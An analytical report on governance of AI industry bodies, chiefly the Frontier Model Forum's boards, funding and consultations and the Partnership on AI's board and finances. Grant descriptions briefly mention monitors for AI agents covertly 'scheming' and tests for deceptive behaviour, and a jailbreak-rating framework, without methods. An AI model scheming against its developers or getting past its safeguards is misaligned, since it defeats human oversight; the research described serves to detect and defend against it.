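# Advisory boards, civil-society consultation and funding in AI industry governance bodies

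## What industry safety bodies, advisory boards and consultations are

An industry body is an organisation that companies in one industry set up, and mainly pay for, to act on a problem they share. In artificial intelligence (AI), such bodies write safety practices, pass warnings between companies and fund research. Several also invite civil society to take part, meaning non-profit groups, unions, academics and community organisations that are neither companies nor governments.

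Offers of boards and consultation tend to be loosely worded. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 as a joint body for developers of the most capable AI models. At the launch, Google's *Frontier Model Forum* promised both an advisory board and an executive board, and the Forum's *Our purpose* includes a plan to consult civil society. An executive board can hire, spend and decide, while an advisory board can only make recommendations, and a company may never again contact the people it consults.

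### Why rivals cooperate, and why outsiders doubt them

AI developers compete for customers, staff and computing power, but they also have reasons to work together. If one company's model helps somebody carry out a serious attack, legislators are unlikely to direct their anger at that company alone, so each developer has a stake in how careful its rivals are. Developers also need many of the same methods. A test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, for example, is expensive to design, and keeping it secret wins few customers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew on this argument in 2023 when he said that the Forum would help to coordinate best practices and share safety research. Following a common standard also gives a company something to show worried customers and officials.

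Another motive is to avoid government regulation. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), a critique of how technology companies use ethical language, is one of several works that treat this as a main motive. It quotes an ethnographer of Silicon Valley who found it "a routine experience" at ethics events to hear people describe ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government rules. The most recent case fits that account only partly. In September 2026, at a time of rising public fear about AI, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). But the companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight, and turned to creating their own after a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, *Google, OpenAI,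 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Outsiders who doubt industry bodies mostly worry about incentives. Members draft the standards they will have to meet, pay the staff who assess whether they comply, and can usually leave if the body causes them trouble. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, draws on finance, where self-regulatory organisations (private bodies that make and enforce rules for their own industry, usually under a government agency) are long established. Steele accepts a narrow role for such bodies in AI but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. This leaves open how much good a well-designed one could do within that role.

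### Four roles for outsiders, ranked by power

The strongest role outsiders can have is a seat on the operating board, which is the board that controls an organisation's budget, staff and decisions, whatever it is called. If companies and outside groups both have votes on that board, the organisation is a multistakeholder body. An advisory board is a group of outsiders whose advice the operating board may ignore. In a consultation, the organisation asks outsiders for their views before it makes a decision but gives them no vote. When it informs outsiders, it only tells them what it is doing.

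The usual scale for ranking such roles comes from American city politics. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, and had seen officials call almost anything participation. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted these practices into eight rungs by how much power residents had over the result. The right-hand column below applies the ladder to industry bodies.

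| Rung | In Arnstein's city programmes | Nearest equivalent in an industry body |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials seat residents on committees to win their support | An advisory board that exists for its list of names |
| 2. Therapy | Officials set out to "cure" residents instead of fixing the problem | No close match |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way, often late | Published reports and briefings |
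| 4. Consultation | Surveys, neighbourhood meetings, public hearings | Calls for comment, workshops |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise without limit, or hold a few seats and lose the votes | A working advisory board, or a token minority on the operating board |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | An operating board on which outsiders can block decisions |
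| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold a clear majority or a veto | An operating board with an outside majority |
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run the programme | A body that outsiders run on company money |

Advisory boards appear on both the first and fifth rungs of Arnstein's ladder, so the name alone does not show which kind a board is. The committees on the first rung existed mostly in name, and at their meetings the officials advised the citizens. On the fifth rung, citizens give real advice that sometimes has an effect, but the people in power still judge whether it is legitimate or feasible. A seat on the operating board does not necessarily bring more influence, since a few hand-picked members who answer to no constituency are, in Arnstein's phrase, "easily outvoted and outfoxed".

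A blocking minority is the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision. With *N* seats and *q* votes needed to pass a motion, it is *N* − *q* + 1. In Philadelphia's Model Cities programme, the residents' organisation won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. If a simple majority of all members decides, blocking a motion takes six votes, one more than the residents had. Under a two-thirds rule, which requires eight votes to pass a motion, four would have been enough. The residents did have a separate veto, because the city's agency could not send a plan to the city council until they had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated their differences. They also had a contract worth more than $20,000 a month, which paid for their own organisers and planners. In New Haven, Connecticut, a neighbourhood corporation had more power, with eleven of twenty-one seats and $110,000 of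 a $117,000 planning grant. In both cities, federal law still left the final decision to the city council.

Of the first seventy-five cities in the programme, about fifteen shared power with residents to a significant degree, and all but one of these did so because residents angrily demanded it, rather than on their own initiative. This is awkward for industry bodies, because the companies normally design the outsiders' role and then invite people to fill it.

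Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification, since neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc and real programmes might need 150 rungs with less distinct boundaries. It is harder to apply to AI because Arnstein's residents had to live with the outcome and could organise a neighbourhood around it, whereas a professor on an AI company's advisory board may not represent any particular group. The ladder also measures only power, not expertise. A technical adviser with no vote could well improve a safety test more than a voting member who does not understand it.

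### Two legal forms and what they disclose

Two kinds of US tax-exempt organisation recur among these bodies, each named after its paragraph in the tax code. A 501(c)(6) is a business league, a category that includes trade associations. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) defines it as an association of persons with a common business interest, whose purpose is to promote that interest, so it can legally put its members' interests first. It may lobby for that purpose, but may have to either tell members how much of their dues it spent on lobbying or pay a tax on that amount. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, which must operate exclusively for purposes the law recognises, such as science or education. The IRS forbids it to serve private interests, so it would breach its status by putting its members' interests first. It may lobby only if lobbying is not a substantial part of its work.

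Neither a 501(c)(3) nor a 501(c)(6) generally has to tell the public who funds it. Both must let people inspect their application for exemption and their annual returns for three years, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. Those returns show total revenue, but the public copy may leave out contributors' names. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a 501(c)(3) gives the agency the names of its larger contributors, generally those who give $5,000 or more in a year, while a 501(c)(6) reports only the amounts and keeps the names in its own files. Private foundations, a kind of 501(c)(3), must leave the names in the public copy. They typically draw much of their support from a small number of sources, as the IRS's *EO operational requirements* explains.

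Trade associations' funding is even harder to trace. The IRS normally treats dues to a 501(c)(6) as payment for membership benefits, not as contributions. The contributors' schedule covers only contributions, so a company's dues would not appear there, even as an anonymous amount. Unless the association publishes the figures, outsiders can learn its total income but have no sure way to learn what each company paid.

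### Capture

A body is captured when it serves the companies it should check instead of the public it claims to serve. The idea goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler. His 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, made the phrase "regulatory capture" famous without using it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can tax, forbid and compel, and companies want those powers used against their competitors.

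One of Stigler's examples is state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railway hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat. States with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if they wanted to protect public highways, so industry interests were only part of the explanation even in Stigler's own figures. An essay on ProMarket, a University of Chicago site on economics and politics, lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article and cites the article's most famous sentence as the main example.

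Stigler was writing about governments. A voluntary body cannot coerce anyone, and its founders control it from the start, so nobody needs to take it over. But part of his argument still applies. Stigler listed three things that limit what an industry gains from state regulation: small firms get more say than their size warrants, public procedures are slow and costly, and powerful outsiders gain entry to the industry's councils. Companies that build their own body can avoid all three, because they write the membership rules and procedures and choose which outsiders to let in.

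Funding is the simplest way for companies to capture a governance body. If a few companies supply the budget and can withdraw it, the staff know without being told which findings would be unwelcome.

A financially secure body can still depend on companies for information. Arnstein describes a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six playgrounds for small children in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. Black representatives asked why four of the six were going to the white district. The city official gave a long technical explanation about land prices and available property. Most residents could not follow it, and they endorsed the plan. Observers from a federal agency knew the budget allowed fairer options. An outside adviser who sees only the test results an AI company chooses to share is in much the same position as those residents.

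Influence through a shared outlook is the hardest kind to detect, because nobody involved need feel any pressure. Advisers and company staff may have the same training and move between the same jobs, and so come to agree on which questions are reasonable. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, cites research in which companies favour procedural words such as "safety" and "trust" over openly political ones, and employees responsible for ethics turn it into process management. Each kind of influence needs its own remedy. An endowment protects a board from a donor's displeasure but does not supply missing data, and full access to the data would not help a board whose members already think as the company does.

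### Ethics washing

Critics who think a company's outside advisers are there for show often call the arrangement ethics washing. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* defines the term as a company adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid burdensome regulation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* instead emphasizes ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

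The charge is hard to prove because it is a claim about both motive and effect. An advisory board that meets four times a year and publishes nothing looks the same from outside whether the company set it up sincerely or for publicity. If the company's conduct stays the same, it may have ignored its advisers, or they may have approved of what it was already doing, and if its conduct changes, it might have done so anyway. Much of the evidence is therefore testimony from insiders. Rodrigo Ochigame, who worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab and collaborated with the Partnership on AI, a body that brings companies and non-profits together, wrote in 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid "legally enforceable restrictions of controversial technologies". His account is serious evidence of what one participant saw, but it cannot establish what every company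 intended.

*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that a board's mandate may be so narrow that its work could do little good even if everyone involved were sincere. On this argument, a company's own ethics board can hardly start a push for firm limits on the use of AI in policing or credit scoring. Anyone can check for this problem by reading the mandate, without guessing at motives. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but warns against dismissing all ethical work along with it.

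### Five questions for every case

Motives are hard to establish, so it makes more sense to ask about things that can be checked against bylaws, accounts and events. The same five questions apply to every body, whether it calls its outsiders advisers, members or governors.

1. **Who appoints the outsiders, and who can remove them?** Advisers whom the companies choose and can drop at will have a reason to be agreeable. Those whom an outside group elects have somebody else to answer to.
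2. **What can they block?** The answer depends on the voting rule as well as the number of seats, and on which decisions come to a vote at all.
3. **Who pays, and who can stop paying?** Ring-fenced funding, meaning money committed in advance that the donor can no longer withdraw or redirect, gives a body more freedom than yearly dues of the same size.
4. **What must the body publish?** The most useful document is a reasoned response, a published statement of which advice the body accepted, which it refused, and why. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether anybody listened.
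5. **What happened when outsiders and companies disagreed?** Years of agreement reveal little about who holds power. One open dispute, in which the companies either gave way or went ahead regardless, can reveal more than the whole of a charter.

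## The Frontier Model Forum: an advisory board announced in 2023 and not listed in 2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, which Google published on its blog, they said they planned to consult civil society and governments "in the coming weeks" about the Forum's design and ways to work together. "Over the coming months" the Forum would set up an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives to help guide its strategy and priorities. The founding companies would also settle the Forum's charter, governance and funding. On that timetable, outsiders could have commented while the companies were still deciding who would hold power in the Forum, when their views could have made the most difference.

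Three months later the Forum named its first executive director, Chris Meserole, who had run the AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Its announcement, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, repeated the promise of an advisory board in "the coming months", and Reuters (2023) reported it. The weeks set aside for consultation had passed by then, but the announcement contains no account of whom the companies had consulted or what they had heard.

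In May 2024, ten months after the launch, the Frontier Model Forum still had both promises on its website, still due within weeks and months. Among other slight changes to the wording, the companies now planned to consult on "the work of the Forum" instead of "the design of the Forum". This may be only an editor's tidying, but it gives outsiders less room to object to matters of design, such as a board made up only of companies. Groups consulted on the work can mostly suggest topics for the next paper.

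The companies had settled most of the design by then. The Forum's first tax return, republished by Siviq, a database of American non-profits' filings, covers July 2023 to June 2024. In that year the Forum drew up its "foundational governing documents and policies", gave each voting member the right to appoint one director, and took in $2 million in dues. There is no sign of an advisory board in the return. It lists four volunteers. The IRS asks organisations to include unpaid directors in that figure, and the Forum had four unpaid directors at the end of the year, which leaves no unpaid advisers. This is only weak evidence, because the figure can be an estimate and would exclude any advisers whom the Forum paid.

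As of September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum says it is run by an executive director, overseen by an operating board of representatives from the member companies. This description of its governance mentions no advisory board, existing or planned. Its annual report for 2024–25 names no advisers. Its *Updates* for June 2025 to February 2026 cover grants, an annual letter and progress on sharing information about threats, but no appointment of advisers. None of these documents explains what happened to the advisory board or reports on the consultation planned for the summer of 2023.

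The Forum may have received outside advice even though it lists no advisory board. The founders may well have called academics and officials in August 2023, and in his letter in the annual report Meserole thanks experts from academia, civil society and the public sector for their time and insights. An advisory board may even have met in private for a while, though the Forum had announced the board twice and would have had good reason to announce its members too. The companies may also have decided that working groups did the job better. More than three years after the launch, no adviser's name appears to have been made public, and the public does not know whether the companies dropped the plan or postponed it.

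### Who sits on the board and who pays

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six board members, one from each member company. Amazon and Meta had joined the four founding companies by then.

| Company | Board member | Job title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
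| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Judging by their titles, at least four of the six work in policy or public affairs, and none is a researcher or engineer. They may still know a great deal about safety. But people in such jobs also manage their company's relations with governments, so they have a professional interest in how legislators will see the Forum's work.

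The Forum's first tax return can easily mislead readers about its independence. It lists four of the five voting board members as "independent", which on this form means, roughly, that a director took no pay from the organisation and had no significant business dealings with it. An employee of a company that funds the organisation can qualify, and the four independent members were company representatives. The fifth voting member was apparently Meserole, who worked full-time for the Forum and is listed as both a director and an officer. He did not count as independent because he drew a salary from the Forum.

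Board seats come with membership, so the membership rules matter. The annual report lists three criteria: the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute to the Forum. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, as it stood in June 2025, spelled out the safety criterion. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that its internal reviews can delay or suspend a release, and support outside evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. These requirements, which an applicant could fail, are much more specific than the "strong commitment" to safety that the founders asked for in 2023.

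But the first criterion excludes almost every university, union and campaign group, however much they know about safety, because they do not build or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. It says it chose this looser definition to include "a wider set of stakeholders", but those stakeholders are still AI developers.

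Members' fees pay for the Forum. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The tax return for the 12 months to June 2024 records the same $2 million, all as membership dues, but does not break it down by company. Each company may pay a flat $500,000, since four founders paying that amount would make $2 million and six members would make $3 million. The return also lists exactly $500,000 still owed to the Forum at the end of June 2024, which would fit one late payment. If the guess is right, no company contributes more than another, and losing any one of the six would cut the Forum's income by a sixth.

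In its first year the Forum spent $1.03 million, about half of what it took in. Legal fees of $202,000 and advertising of $165,000 made up more than a third of the spending. The timing of hiring helps explain these figures, since Meserole started in October 2023 and the Forum hired its first other employee in March 2024. The annual report's breakdown suggests that programmes rose from 55% of spending in 2024 to 61% in 2025, while administration fell from 42% to 35% and development rose from 3% to 4%. If the 2024 share applies to the year in the tax return, programmes received about $565,000, a small sum for a body set up to find best practices for an entire industry.

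### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's members have put more money into a separate AI Safety Fund, which the Forum announced together with Meserole's appointment. The fund pays outside researchers to study the risks of the most capable models, and above all to develop ways of testing them. It began with more than $10 million, over three times the Forum's 2025 revenue, and the annual report now gives its size as $12 million. Four of the eight donors were the founding companies. The others were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and former Google head Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences appears in his place on later lists. The published figures are totals, so the companies' share is unknown.

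At first the donors kept some distance from the grants. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, was to administer the fund with help from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. A company that opposed a proposal would have had to persuade the institute, which had its own staff, and committee members who did not work for the industry.

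The committee may help explain the missing advisory board. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) appeared the day after the Forum's announcement and repeated its sentence about an advisory board almost exactly, except that the fund, not the Forum, would now establish the board. Somebody at Meridian may have adapted the text carelessly, or the partners may have had only one board in mind, which became the fund's committee. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the Forum's website, where a board for the Forum was still listed as planned in May 2024. A committee that advises on research grants would also be a poor substitute for one that helps set the whole organisation's strategy.

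Meridian ran the first round in 2024 without an open competition, approaching researchers it had chosen. Twelve recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each, for work on biosafety tests, ways to address dangerous capabilities and the detection of deceptive behaviour by AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* stressed that Meridian administered the fund independently. It also mentioned the advisory committee but did not name its members.

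The second round began under Meridian and ended under the Forum. Meridian issued open calls in late 2024, and the last of them closed in January 2025, according to an early version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over management of the fund. In November it awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $473,000. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* put the number of proposals at over 100 and called the review "rigorous", but did not identify the reviewers. Meridian's reviewers may have ranked the proposals before they left, leaving the Forum to do little more than approve the payments, or the Forum may equally have chosen the recipients itself.

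The handover removed most of the separation between the corporate donors and the grants. The fund's manager now answers to a board that includes all four founding companies but none of the philanthropic donors. Amazon and Meta also have seats, although the Forum does not list either as a supporter of the fund, so they gained some authority over money they had apparently not given. The Forum has not published a rule on whether the board approves individual grants, so it is unclear how much they use that authority.

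This matters more because the fund pays for research on deployed frontier models, which are largely the donors' own products. One second-round grant went to Apollo Research for monitors that can catch AI agents "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Another went to SecureBio to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Researchers who hope for another grant know that bad results from either project would embarrass at least one company on the Forum's board.

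There is no evidence that any company has interfered, and the recipients do not look like the choices of a donor avoiding trouble. An earlier grant helped SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help somebody solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Regulators, academics and the companies' safety teams can all use the test. Meridian's closure forced a change in the fund, and the companies did not set out to take it over.

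Still, the donors could presumably have looked for another independent administrator. A notice on the AI Safety Fund's website said the Forum was chosen for its "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to align research spending with emerging safety priorities. This reasoning has some merit, since people who talk to the developers every week will know which tests the developers lack and may be able to arrange access to models. But until 2025 the fund had advertised its distance from the companies, and the notice now presented closeness to them as an advantage. The change probably does most harm to research that the companies would never think of commissioning, and nobody would notice its absence from a list of grants.

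The two rounds add up to $9.2 million, which leaves a little under $3 million of the original $12 million. According to Meserole's letter, more than $10 million has already been allocated, which would leave less than $2 million. The remainder will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent bottlenecks, according to the August 2026 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, which does not mention an advisory committee.

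### The consultation that does take place

Outsiders do take part in the Forum's technical work. Its biosafety group, for example, holds regular meetings of experts from inside and outside the member companies. According to the Forum, those meetings informed three papers between December 2024 and May 2025. One classified biological safety tests, and another discussed the level of biological capability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. The third, from March 2025, sorted information about companies' test results into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see and what should stay private.

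The public has a stake in where those lines run. Yet the annual report presents the scheme as preliminary thinking "across FMF member firms" and does not list the outside experts or describe their views. Readers can't tell whether the experts changed the paper substantially or raised objections that were rejected. The same report does, though, name all ten speakers on a panel that the Forum held during the AI summit in France in February 2025. There may be good reasons to keep biosecurity experts anonymous, but the report could have briefly described their disagreements without naming them.

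In autumn 2026, the Forum also invited public comments on a framework for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, in this case to obtain help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026) reported on the framework in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* on 10 November. The comment period runs until 21 December, so outsiders have had at least 41 days to respond, which is workable for a technical document. The Forum calls this first version preliminary and has committed to updating it, so good comments could influence the update.

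The Frontier Model Forum involved its members much earlier than the public. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* carries endorsements from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of the endorsements are by people who sit on the Forum's board, and none are from outside the membership. Anthropic's representative thanked the security experts "across member companies who put this together". Everyone else can send comments to an email address. The Forum will review them "in consultation with our members" and include what it considers relevant. It has not committed to publishing the comments or explaining why it rejected any of them.

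This arrangement is weak for a framework meant to help organisations decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, because the members have an interest in the ratings. A company whose model has a flaw would often prefer a lower rating. If an independent security researcher writes in to say that the scale is too lenient, the companies whose products it will rate help to decide whether the objection is relevant, and the researcher may never hear the outcome. The arrangement is consultation, the fourth rung on Arnstein's ladder.

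A reasoned response would take the Forum's staff perhaps a few days. The comment period is still open in early December 2026, so the Forum could still write one. Even so, the consultation would cover only a single technical document on jailbreak ratings, which gives commenters no opportunity to discuss who should sit on the board. In 2023 the companies had promised to consult on the design of the Forum itself.

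### The case for a company-only board

A board made up of companies is defensible for the Forum, which calls itself "industry-supported", has registered as a business league and does not claim to be a public regulator. People don't usually expect a trade association to give its critics a vote.

The board consists mainly of policy staff, so adding a professor of public health or a former regulator would hardly lower its technical knowledge. The companies' engineers know things about frontier models that few outsiders can know, and a body that writes safety practices needs them, but they contribute through the working groups, which already include outside experts. This weakens the usual argument that outsiders lack the expertise to serve on the board.

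Confidentiality is a better argument for excluding outsiders. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities in their models, threats against them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that has found a working jailbreak will be reluctant to describe it in front of someone who might publish it, and the public is safer if the company still warns its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page describes the original mandate as a mechanism between industry, civil society and government, but only member companies have signed so far. Starting with them may be sensible, but an adviser can still discuss the Forum's budget, research priorities or choice of a new fund administrator without seeing any live vulnerabilities.

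A small board of companies with similar interests should also be able to act quickly. The Forum's record on this is mixed, since its information-sharing agreement came 20 months after the launch even though the board had no outside directors. Speed is also a reason only to deny outsiders votes, because the operating board can act without an advisory board's advice when it needs to move quickly.

The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby. Its first tax return is consistent with this, because the Forum ticked the box for organisations that spend no more than $2,000 on lobbying and do all of it in-house. This answers the most common complaint against trade associations, but the Forum can still influence policy, because tax law defines lobbying narrowly. One of the Forum's three mandates is to support the development of standards, and its website has a section for "public comments", the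 usual American term for submissions to government consultations. The companies would also shape the rules without lobbying if officials adopted safety practices that the companies wrote together.

These arguments justify keeping some secrets from outsiders, and perhaps denying them a vote, but they do not explain why the Forum has no advisory board. Such a board would have seen only what the companies chose to show it and would have had no power to delay them.

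Each company appoints its own director to the operating board. No constituency elected the outside experts in the working groups, and they have no vote on the board and cannot block anything. If the companies disagree, one of them might side with the experts, but the experts cannot rely on that.

The Forum's funding is somewhat better protected than ordinary yearly dues. The 2025 membership rules require a company to commit to at least three years of financial support, so a member that dislikes a report should not be able to cancel its next payment, though it can let the commitment expire. If the founders' three years began in 2023, they have already ended. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that three of the four founders are planning a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. There is no sign that they mean to leave the Forum,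 but they are free to choose which body to fund.

The Forum publishes more than the law requires. It voluntarily releases technical papers and an annual report that lists its directors and breaks down its spending. However, it does not publish reasoned responses to outsiders.

There is no public record of a disagreement between the Forum and the people it consults. They may have agreed about everything, but it is at least as likely that outsiders without a formal role have had no occasion to disagree in public. The advisory board is the nearest thing to a test. The companies announced it twice and later stopped mentioning it, and no outsider held a position in the Forum from which to demand an explanation.

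## The Partnership on AI: companies and non-profits on one board

Outsiders have about half the votes on the operating board of the Partnership on AI, which on paper places it at "partnership", the sixth rung of Arnstein's ladder. They have never had a vote in the Frontier Model Forum, which several of the same companies founded almost seven years later. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Partnership on AI*. They wanted it to formulate best practices, improve public understanding of AI and provide an open forum for discussion. The Partnership is a 501(c)(3) charity, while the Forum is a business league.

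### Who holds the seats

The founders completed the first board in January 2017. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) reported that Tom Gruber of Apple and six others were joining. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, and the first board had six of each. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had a seat, while Google and DeepMind alternated in the sixth. The other six directors came from civil society, universities and philanthropy.

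Some directors are hard to classify as company or non-profit. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was one of the first outsiders on the board when he worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit. A more recent roster, Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, lists 18 directors, including Brittany Smith of OpenAI. They split evenly between companies and non-profits only if OpenAI now counts as a company and the BBC, a public broadcaster, counts as a non-profit.

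The two sides may also have had unequal numbers of directors for a time. ProPublica's summary of the Partnership's filings, *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, shows six directors from the founding companies and three outsiders on the 2018 tax return. The 2018 list may be incomplete, since the 2020 list omits Rebecca Finlay, who joined the board early that year.

About five years after the founding, the board changed its bylaws. Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* set a target of 18 directors within three years and opened the company seats to firms other than the founders. The board appears to fill its own vacancies, with help from a Nominations Committee then chaired by Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts. The Partnership's member organisations, which it calls partners, do not appear to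 elect anyone. Directors from outside the companies are therefore chosen by a board on which companies have about half the votes, and no outside constituency can recall them.

The founding companies still held all six of their original seats on the roster of 18, and Intel, Capital One and OpenAI held the other three company seats. When Ben Coppin of DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM later finished their terms, the Partnership on AI replaced them with Helen King of Google DeepMind and Roslyn Docktor of IBM. Microsoft's director, Natasha Crampton, also represents the company on the Frontier Model Forum's board.

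Equal seats let companies and non-profits each block a motion only if nobody else votes. Suppose a simple majority of all directors decides. On a board of 18, a motion would need 10 votes, so either side's nine directors could block it by voting together. But Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, reports 19 voting members. It names 18 directors apart from the staff, so the nineteenth is apparently Finlay, now the chief executive. With 19 members, a motion would still need 10 votes, but blocking it would also take 10. Neither side could block a motion alone, and Finlay would decide whenever the other directors split evenly. Directors probably seldom vote in such blocs. The board's decision to make Finlay chief executive in 2021 was unanimous, according to *Rebecca Finlay named as CEO*, a letter from Horvitz, the Microsoft scientist who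 chaired the board.

### Who pays

The founding companies started the Partnership with multi-year grants. The Partnership received the money faster than it could spend it and built up a reserve.

| Year | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Surplus or deficit ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | +6.63 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | +7.26 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | −1.10 | 12.78 |
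| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | −0.76 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | −2.46 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | −1.42 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | −1.55 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | +0.65 | 7.24 |

The reserve gave the Partnership some of the protection that ring-fenced funding would have. From 2019 to 2023 the Partnership spent $7.3 million more than it took in, which was possible because the companies had paid early. This protection shrank each year, and by the end of 2023 more than half the reserve was gone.

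Companies supplied 80% of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2024 and philanthropy 14%, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Based on the revenue in its tax return, those shares come to about $7.2 million and $1.3 million. Most of the remaining 6% was rental income.

Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists 53% of 2025 revenue as coming from companies and 47% from philanthropy. The report gives no total, so it is unclear whether this apparent large move towards independence came from companies giving less or foundations giving more. If revenue stayed at $9.0 million, companies cut their giving by about $2.4 million. If companies gave the same $7.2 million as before, total revenue rose to about $13.6 million, with $6.4 million from foundations. The change may also be temporary, because American accounting rules generally count a multi-year grant in the year the donor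 commits it. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, awarded the Partnership $800,000 in 2020 to cover two and a half years.

The tax return also partly shows how much the Partnership relies on big donors. To show that it has broad public support, a charity adds up five years of income and sets aside whatever each large donor gave above 2% of the total. For 2020 to 2024 the total was $35.0 million, so the threshold was about $701,000, and the amount above it came to $15.0 million. If *n* donors passed the threshold, they gave 15.0 + 0.7*n* million dollars in total. Six such donors would have given $19.2 million, or 58% of all contributions. The public copy does not name the donors, and some may be foundations.

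Companies cannot tie most of this money to particular projects. The Partnership on AI treats "primary corporate funding" as general support so that funders do not gain undue influence over its agenda. A company therefore cannot pay only for the studies it likes, although it can give less the following year. Because this rule covers only "primary" funding, companies may also give money on other terms. In July 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) mentioned additional support from partners for one specific project, but those partners may not have been companies.

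Some of the outside directors also represent funders. An older version of the Partnership on AI's governance page lists the MacArthur and Ford foundations among the Partnership's donors. Eric Sears of MacArthur was vice-chair for years, and Lori McGlinchey of Ford joined the board in 2024. These directors do not depend on company money, and their employers could also threaten to stop funding the Partnership.

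### How a recommendation is made

In 2017 the Partnership planned working groups that would develop best practices by topic and by sector, as Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* reported. The method has stayed much the same. The board approves the overall research plan. Staff then gather views from partners and other experts through working groups and workshops, such as a 2024 workshop where more than 50 people discussed safeguards for openly available models. Staff turn what they hear into a draft, sometimes ask the public to comment on it, publish the result under the Partnership's name, and then try to persuade companies to adopt it.

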